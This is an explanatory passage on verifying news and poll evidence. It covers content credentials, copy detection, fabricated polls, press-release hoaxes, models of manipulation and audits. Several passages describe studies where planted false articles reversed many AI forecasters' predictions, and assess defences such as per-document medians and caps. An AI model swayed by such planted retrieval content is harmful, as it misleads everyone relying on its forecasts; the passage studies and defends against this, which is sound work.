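Few images had credentials in mid-2026. The International Press Telecommunications Council, which sets technical standards for news media, uses an automated crawler to count the images that have them. *C2PA content credentials*, its report, found them on 15 of 6,845 images (0.22 per cent), four of which came from the council's own website. Thirteen of the 15 passed every check, one had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. The share had risen from 0.09 per cent in May, but these numbers are too small to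 establish a trend.

OpenAI had signed six of the 15, more than anyone else. A reader can learn from such a signature that an image came from an AI tool, but a fabricator can remove it or use a tool that doesn't sign. Platforms also miss labels that are present. IPTC describes a March 2026 study by the publication Indicator in which Instagram recognised some images from Meta's AI tool as AI-generated, while LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Those images carried an older kind of label. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July, so its support may improve.

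The crawl suggests that readers still rarely encounter signed content. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* (2026) calls 2025 a turning point, which may be true of the number of companies and products involved. An AI forecaster, which mostly reads text, would benefit even less than human readers at present. If publishers signed their articles, the forecaster's software should check the signatures before the model reads anything, because the models in Lu and Zhang's study reacted almost identically whichever publisher's name a false article carried. Verified signatures would also make a publisher allow-list much harder to evade.

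### Detecting copied errors

A program can compare the content of unsigned web pages to estimate which sources are reliable and which copy from others. The method in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) treats shared mistakes as evidence of copying, because two careful websites will both give the right date for a debate but will seldom give the same wrong date independently.

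Suppose every site is right 80 per cent of the time and each question has ten equally likely wrong answers. Two independent sites then give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.004. If one site copies 80 per cent of its answers from the other, that probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.004, or about 0.161. One shared error thus has a likelihood ratio of about 40 in favour of copying. A shared correct answer has a ratio of only 0.768/0.64 = 1.2, so about 20 shared correct answers provide as much evidence as one shared error.

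Suppose five sites report how much money candidate A's campaign has left. Two give $2.1 million and three give $1.2 million, so a simple count favours the lower figure. But the three sites have made the same two mistakes about past events. Even if the probability that one site copied another started at 1 per cent, the two shared errors raise it to about 94 per cent.

If the program identifies two of the three sites as copiers, the original keeps its full vote. The second site counts for 0.2, the share of its answers it finds independently, and the third for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Together they have 1.24 votes, so the other figure, $2.1 million, wins with two. If the copiers took everything from the original, the three sites would count as one. The program then uses the accepted answers to update its estimate of each site's accuracy, recalculates the votes and repeats until the results settle.

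Dong and other colleagues extended the method in 2010 to indirect copying, where one site copies a second that has copied a third. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), a Google team that included Dong estimated the reliability of 119 million web pages from the facts they contained. These methods work best on large collections of comparable facts, such as product details or people's employers.

The origin of breaking news is much harder to verify. A planted story may be the first thing a site has published, so there is no earlier reporting to compare. Twenty outlets that accurately copy one agency will look independent until the agency makes an identifiable mistake and they all repeat it. A fabricator who controls five sites can also fill them with accurate, slightly different reports and coordinate only the planted story.

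Poll aggregators use a simpler rule because they know which firm issued each poll. Silver Bulletin limits the total weight of one firm's polls in a given period, however many it publishes. Decision Desk HQ averages a campaign's later internal polls with its first one, so they count as a single poll. These rules reduce the influence of someone who publishes many fake polls under one firm's name, but not of someone who invents several firms.

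### Newcomers, deceived outlets and paid wires

Strict checks on origin also exclude honest newcomers. Suppose five of 100 new polling firms are fake. If a check rejects 60 per cent of the fakes and 10 per cent of the honest firms, it excludes three fakes and nine or ten honest firms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage a fake poll can do and how badly forecasters need more polls. Europe Elects' *Pollster Database* instead lists every organisation that publishes European voting figures, with a profile of each and a warning that some do not meet minimum industry standards.

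False reports can also come from familiar outlets. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. US share prices fell sharply for a few minutes. Anyone who checked the account would have found it genuine. A digital signature made with a separate key might have exposed the post, unless the hackers had stolen that key too.

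In November 2016, Bloomberg believed a fake press release about accounting errors at Vinci, a French construction company, and published false headlines based on it. Vinci's shares fell by as much as 18 per cent. A signature proving where the headlines came from would not have helped, because Bloomberg really had published them. France's financial regulator later fined Bloomberg €5 million for failing to check the release, and a court reduced the fine to €3 million.

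Paid press-release wires make this kind of deception easier. A company pays a wire to distribute its announcement, and news sites and financial services often republish the text automatically. A false claim can then appear on a respected website without a journalist having checked it. In August 2000, Mark Jakob used his former employer, Internet Wire, to distribute a fake press release claiming that the chief executive of Emulex, a technology company, had resigned and that the company would restate its earnings. Other news services repeated the claims, and Emulex lost about 60 per cent of its market value within minutes. Jakob, who had bet on a fall in the share price, made about $240,000 and later went to prison.

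A false report that Walmart had partnered with Litecoin spread in the same way in 2021. GlobeNewswire, the wire service that carried the release, said someone had used a fraudulent account, and it added more identity checks for its customers. A reader who checked with Litecoin would have found false confirmation, because the Litecoin Foundation's official Twitter account shared the release before Walmart denied it.

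## What should be done with evidence that cannot be verified?

Many reports, including most breaking news and any poll whose firm won't release its data, can't be verified by checking their origin. A forecaster still needs a rule for using them, and a fabricator who learns the rule can adapt to it. If a poll aggregator announces that it gives unknown firms half weight, a fabricator can invent a lead twice as large. Economists have studied which rules work best when the people who supply the evidence know the rule.

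### When everyone expects exaggeration

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) models a sender who knows a fact and reports on it to a decision maker. The sender always wants the decision maker to believe a higher figure than the true one, but lying has drawbacks for the sender that increase with the size of the lie. These could be the effort of falsifying records, a dislike of lying, or the risk of a penalty after a random audit.

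In this model, nearly every sender exaggerates, yet the decision maker is right on average. Suppose campaigns always add three points to their internal polls. Forecasters learn to subtract three points, so a campaign that published its true figure would look three points weaker than it was. Exaggeration continues even though it gains the campaigns nothing on average. The decision maker loses information at the top of the scale, where senders cannot exaggerate any further and all make the highest claims available. As lying becomes easier, more senders join that group.

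Forecasters can make this correction only if they know, as Kartik assumes, which way the sender is biased and roughly how much the sender stands to lose by lying. They often know this for a campaign's own polls, but they did not for Median Strategies, whose invented polls favoured the mayor of Los Angeles in one release and Nevada's Republican governor in another.

### Setting a stricter standard

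Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, study approval tests whose inputs the applicant can secretly falsify. Their main example is a car maker that fits a device to reduce emissions during official tests. In their model, the tester knows what falsification costs and commits to the test in advance.

Suppose a polling firm deserves a place on an aggregator's list if its quality is at least 10 on some scale, and faking each extra point costs a tenth of what the listing is worth. If the aggregator requires a score of 10, a firm of quality 9 will fake one point to get listed. If it requires 20, a firm just below 10 won't try, because faking enough points would cost more than the listing is worth. A firm of quality 12 will still fake the eight points it needs, because they cost less than the listing is worth. The stricter standard therefore admits exactly the firms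 that deserve a listing, even though many of them cheat to reach it.

This works only when faking is expensive. If faking is cheaper, the best test has to approve some bad applicants at random, so that bad applicants gain less from faking. If it is cheaper still, the test must also reject some good applicants. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that when faking costs nothing, a test is informative only if it can detect faking.

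Fabricated polls come close to that last case, since inventing answers to an aggregator's questions takes almost no effort. An aggregator would learn more by asking for something hard to fake, such as records sent directly by the company that ran the survey.

### Promising to rely less on the data

A decision maker can also reduce manipulation by making it less rewarding. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) consider someone who estimates a hidden quality, such as how useful a website is, from data that the website's owner can manipulate. The estimate is the data multiplied by a weight, plus a constant. A larger weight gives owners more reason to manipulate the data, which then become a poorer guide to quality because some owners are better at manipulation than others.

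In the numerical example, true quality and skill at manipulation vary equally and independently. If the decision maker corrects for the average amount of manipulation, the average squared error is (1 − weight)² + weight⁴.

| How the decision maker chooses the weight | Weight | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the data | 0 | 1.00 |
| Assumes that nobody will manipulate | 1 | 1.00 |
| Keeps re-estimating until the weight fits the data | 0.68 | 0.32 |
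| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

A weight of 0.68 is the most accurate one for the data that result from using it, so lowering it slightly reduces accuracy very little on those data. The lower weight also reduces manipulation, and the improvement in the data more than makes up for that loss. But once the better data arrive, the decision maker would do best to use a weight of 0.74. If owners expect that change, they will manipulate more, so the lower weight works only if the decision maker is bound to keep it.

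The promise also has to come from someone important enough to affect how people manipulate evidence. One AI forecaster among hundreds would lose accuracy and deter nobody. A leading poll tracker that published a fixed limit on the weight it gives unknown firms might deter some fabricators, but not those who only want attention. Frankel and Kartik also consider only rules with a single fixed weight. Their result can reverse if the decision maker values the skill behind the manipulation, as a college might value a student's ability to prepare for a test.

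When several kinds of data are available, one suggestion is to reduce the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. A credit score, for example, should rely more on the length of a borrower's credit history if that is harder to change than the current balance. By the same reasoning, polls that sample home addresses should get more weight than polls that use open online panels.

### What a check is worth

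A forecaster who can still investigate a report has to decide whether doing so is worth the effort. In the earlier example, the story that candidate A is withdrawing moves the forecast from 0.3 to about 0.55 if the probability of fabrication is 0.2. Suppose someone who acts on the story gains 100 if it is true and loses 100 if it is false, and someone who doesn't act gains and loses nothing.

Acting immediately is therefore worth about 0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100, or 10.

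Suppose she can first find out whether a genuine report lies behind the story. The probability that one does is 0.58. If one does, the probability of the withdrawal is 0.84, and acting is worth about 67. If not, the probability of the withdrawal falls to 0.15, and she does nothing. Checking first is therefore worth 0.58 × 67, or about 39, so she should be willing to pay up to 29 for the check.

| Probability of fabrication | Best choice without a check | Value of checking first | Most she should pay |
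|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Act, worth 63 | 65 | 2 |
| 0.05 | Act, worth 46 | 57 | 11 |
| 0.2 | Act, worth 10 | 39 | 29 |
| 0.5 | Do nothing, worth 0 | 24 | 24 |

A check is most valuable when the decision is close. If fabrication is very unlikely, a decision-maker would probably act without the check, and if it is very likely, the check usually won't change her decision.

These figures assume a perfect, immediate check. If a fifth of the stories with no genuine report behind them would pass the check because the fabricator had prepared good answers, the check would be worth 23 instead of 29. She should still wait for a perfect check even if the delay cut both the possible gain and the possible loss by 70 per cent.

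An AI forecaster can easily run another search, but the search is a useful check only if it draws on a different source of information. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor did not have one.

### Rules for a report that remains doubtful

Zhang and Stadie propose discounting any event that has only one source, but they have not tested this rule. The AIA Forecaster's supervisor sometimes detected weak sourcing but could not act on it, and the rule would give it a way to do so. Since the supervisor missed the weak sourcing in most runs, a system would need to count the sources of every important claim automatically. The rule would also discount true scoops, and a fabricator could evade it by publishing the story under two names.

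Forecasters can limit how far one original source moves a forecast without having to recognise which reports are false. If a source can multiply the odds by at most five, it can't raise a forecast of 0.15 above 0.47. By comparison, Lu and Zhang's forecaster raised its probability of Tether's insolvency from 0.15 to 0.95.

The cap reduces accuracy when reports are more trustworthy than it assumes. In the withdrawal example, if the probability of fabrication is 0.01, the correct forecast is 0.81, but the cap holds it at 0.68, which adds 0.017 to the expected Brier score. If the probability of fabrication is 0.2, the correct forecast is 0.55. Forecasting 0.81 then adds 0.070 to the expected score, while applying the cap adds 0.018. If these are the only two possibilities, the cap does better on average when the probability of fabrication has more than about a one-in-four chance of being 0.2.

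Forecasters can limit the influence of each document, or each part of an archive, by making a separate forecast from each and taking the median. This is the closest method anyone has tested to a cap on how much one origin can influence a forecast. Lu and Zhang found that making one forecast per document largely protected against a single false article but not against five. A cap would have to treat all five as coming from one origin, and an AI forecaster may not be able to tell that they do.

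A forecaster could also publish two forecasts, one with the doubtful report and one without it, and let readers apply their own estimate of the risk that the report is fake. This needs only one extra run, but whether it helps people make decisions is untested. The second forecast also needs care, because leaving a report out is different from learning that it is fake. Without the withdrawal story, the forecast returns to 0.30. If a check shows that there is no genuine report behind the story, the forecast should fall to 0.15, because a real withdrawal would probably have produced one.

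Waiting for other reports can be worth more than checking the first one. If confirmation of A's withdrawal is as likely as in the earlier example (0.9 within two days if A is leaving, 0.05 if not), someone who acts only after confirmation can expect to gain about 47, compared with 39 from checking the story's origin. The gain is larger because confirmation is evidence about the withdrawal itself. This assumes that the stakes stay the same for two days.

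Waiting for confirmation may have no value where few reporters can follow up. In the earlier example of a captured Ukrainian village, two days without confirmation lowered the probability only from 0.55 to 0.51. With the same stakes, a forecaster would act whether or not confirmation came, so waiting could not improve her decision.

Neither team could test waiting, because their archives contained no later denials of the planted stories. Waiting is easiest for questions with distant answers, and planted articles had less effect on those. When Zhang and Stadie made sure that every part of the system read the false article, the AIA design reversed 53 per cent of opposing forecasts about share prices 7 days ahead and 38 per cent of those 30 days ahead. The Grok design reversed 95 and 39 per cent respectively. Zhang and Stadie also suggest giving less weight to passages that only recently entered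 a search index. That would build in a delay, but it would weaken the response to genuine breaking news and is also untested.

The last option is to abstain. If the possible gain and loss are equal, acting is worthwhile when the probability of success is above 0.5. If a mistake loses twice as much as a success gains, the threshold rises to 0.67, and someone who puts the probability of the withdrawal at 0.55 should do nothing. Zhang and Stadie measured abstention only as a side effect of filtering. When false articles were present, their filter raised the share of stock forecasts too small to act on from 16 to 29 per cent. Lu and Zhang suggest stating more uncertainty when sources disagree, but they have not tested this.

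Refusing to act whenever evidence is doubtful would let a fabricator block a decision by publishing one suspicious article. Whether to act should therefore depend on the adjusted probability and the stakes, not just on whether someone has raised a doubt.

### Raw data, repeated analysis and random audits

An evaluator deciding whether to publish a study or list a pollster can demand more evidence first. Raw data are the most useful evidence to request, as the Wedgewood case showed, because a fabricator then has to invent hundreds of consistent records instead of one table. But a language model can generate consistent respondents cheaply, as Westwood's program shows, so a plausible file is weaker evidence than one sent directly by the survey company.

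Repeating the analysis shows whether the published result follows from the data file. It would catch a pollster who changed a total after the calculation, but not one who altered the answers first, as the Public Sentiment Institute did in Florida. Anyone who reanalysed that file would have obtained the same misleading result.

Repeating the survey avoids this problem but is less precise. If two honest polls each interview 1,000 people in a close race, the difference between their leads has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so a gap of less than about nine points could easily be due to chance. A second poll might expose an invented landslide, but it would rarely expose a fake result near the average.

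Random audits can discourage fabrication without checking everything. Let q be the probability of catching a fabricator, G the gain from a fabrication that goes undetected, and L the penalty for one that doesn't. The fabricator's expected profit is:

(1 − q)G − qL

Fabrication loses money on average when the chance of getting caught, q, is greater than G/(G + L), where G is the gain and L is the penalty. If the gain is $10,000 and the penalty is $40,000, that chance must be more than 20 per cent. If audits detect four in five of the fabricated polls they examine, they would have to cover more than a quarter of all polls.

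The required rate is higher if the fabricator keeps the gain after being caught, as a trader who had already sold at the false price might. The expected profit is then G − qL, so q must exceed G/L, or 25 per cent in this example. If the penalty is smaller than the gain, no amount of auditing can make the fabrication unprofitable.

A fabricator who can start again under a new company name probably faces only a small penalty. If exposure costs only the $1,000 spent on a website and a false identity, and the fabricator loses the $10,000 gain when caught, q must exceed 91 per cent to deter fabrication. FiftyPlusOne's policy of banning any future firm run by the same people raises the penalty, provided it can identify them. Requiring a refundable deposit from new firms would also raise it, though honest newcomers would have to pay the deposit too.

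Perez-Richet and Skreta note that car makers do most emissions testing themselves, while the US Environmental Protection Agency audits their data and runs some tests of its own. Defeat devices get around such tests by reducing emissions only under test conditions. Auditors of polls or research should likewise vary their checks to make them harder to predict.

Unlike investigating only suspicious results, random selection also lets auditors estimate how common fabrication is. If auditors examined 100 randomly chosen polls with a method that never missed a fake and found none, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 per cent of all polls were fabricated.

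### The cost of too much doubt

If people learn that evidence is easy to fabricate, they may dismiss true evidence as well. The liar's dividend is the benefit someone gains by falsely calling a true story fake. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) measured this benefit in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals. Some were then shown an invented response in which the politician called the story false or a deepfake (a realistic fake video), while others were shown no response.

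Calling the story false helped the politician when participants had read about the scandal. In the first experiment, 44 per cent of readers said they would not support a politician who did not respond, but only 32 to 34 per cent said so when the politician claimed the story was misinformation. Even supporters of the opposing party became less critical. The claim mostly failed when participants had watched a video of the scandal.

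It is less clear whether the claims of misinformation worked by making people doubt the facts. In the fifth experiment, which used a more precise question, belief that the politician had made the offensive remark fell from 44 per cent to 35 or 36 per cent. Three earlier experiments found no significant change in belief. Schiff and colleagues also found that claiming misinformation worked better than apologising and at least as well as a plain denial, so calling a report fake may add little to denying it.

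A forecaster should give such denials only modest weight, because politicians have reason to make them whether or not the story is true. Suppose a candidate staying in the race would call the withdrawal story fake 95 per cent of the time, and one about to leave would call it fake 70 per cent of the time. The denial then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70/0.95, or 0.74, and lowers the forecast probability of withdrawal from 0.55 to 0.47.

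Efforts to protect people from misinformation can also make them doubt true news. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) gave people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong either fact-checks, advice on spotting false or biased news, or news coverage of misinformation. Participants then rated the accuracy of true and false claims. In the United States and Poland, most of these interventions lowered belief in true claims, and several lowered belief in false ones. The effects in Hong Kong were not statistically significant.

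Fact-checks that named the source of a false claim had one of the better results in the United States. They lowered accuracy ratings by 0.352 points for false claims and 0.106 points for true ones. If each claim matters equally, these fact-checks do more harm than good when fewer than about 23 per cent of the claims people see are false. Hoes and colleagues argue that most people see much less misinformation than that. However, believing one false claim can do far more damage than doubting one true claim. The effects in the United States had disappeared a week later.

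More specific advice can still make people doubt real information. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* reports that tips for recognising AI images helped people distinguish true headlines from false ones but also lowered their belief in the true ones. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025), however, reports that some simple interventions improved people's ability to recognise fake images by up to 13 percentage points while they continued to trust real ones.

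News outlets can lose readers even when their pictures are genuine. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic. Those who believed an image came from AI were about 10 percentage points less interested in the outlet's newsletter and rated the outlet's quality lower by a similar amount, even when the photograph was authentic. Some of them may have been more suspicious of the photograph because they already distrusted the outlet.
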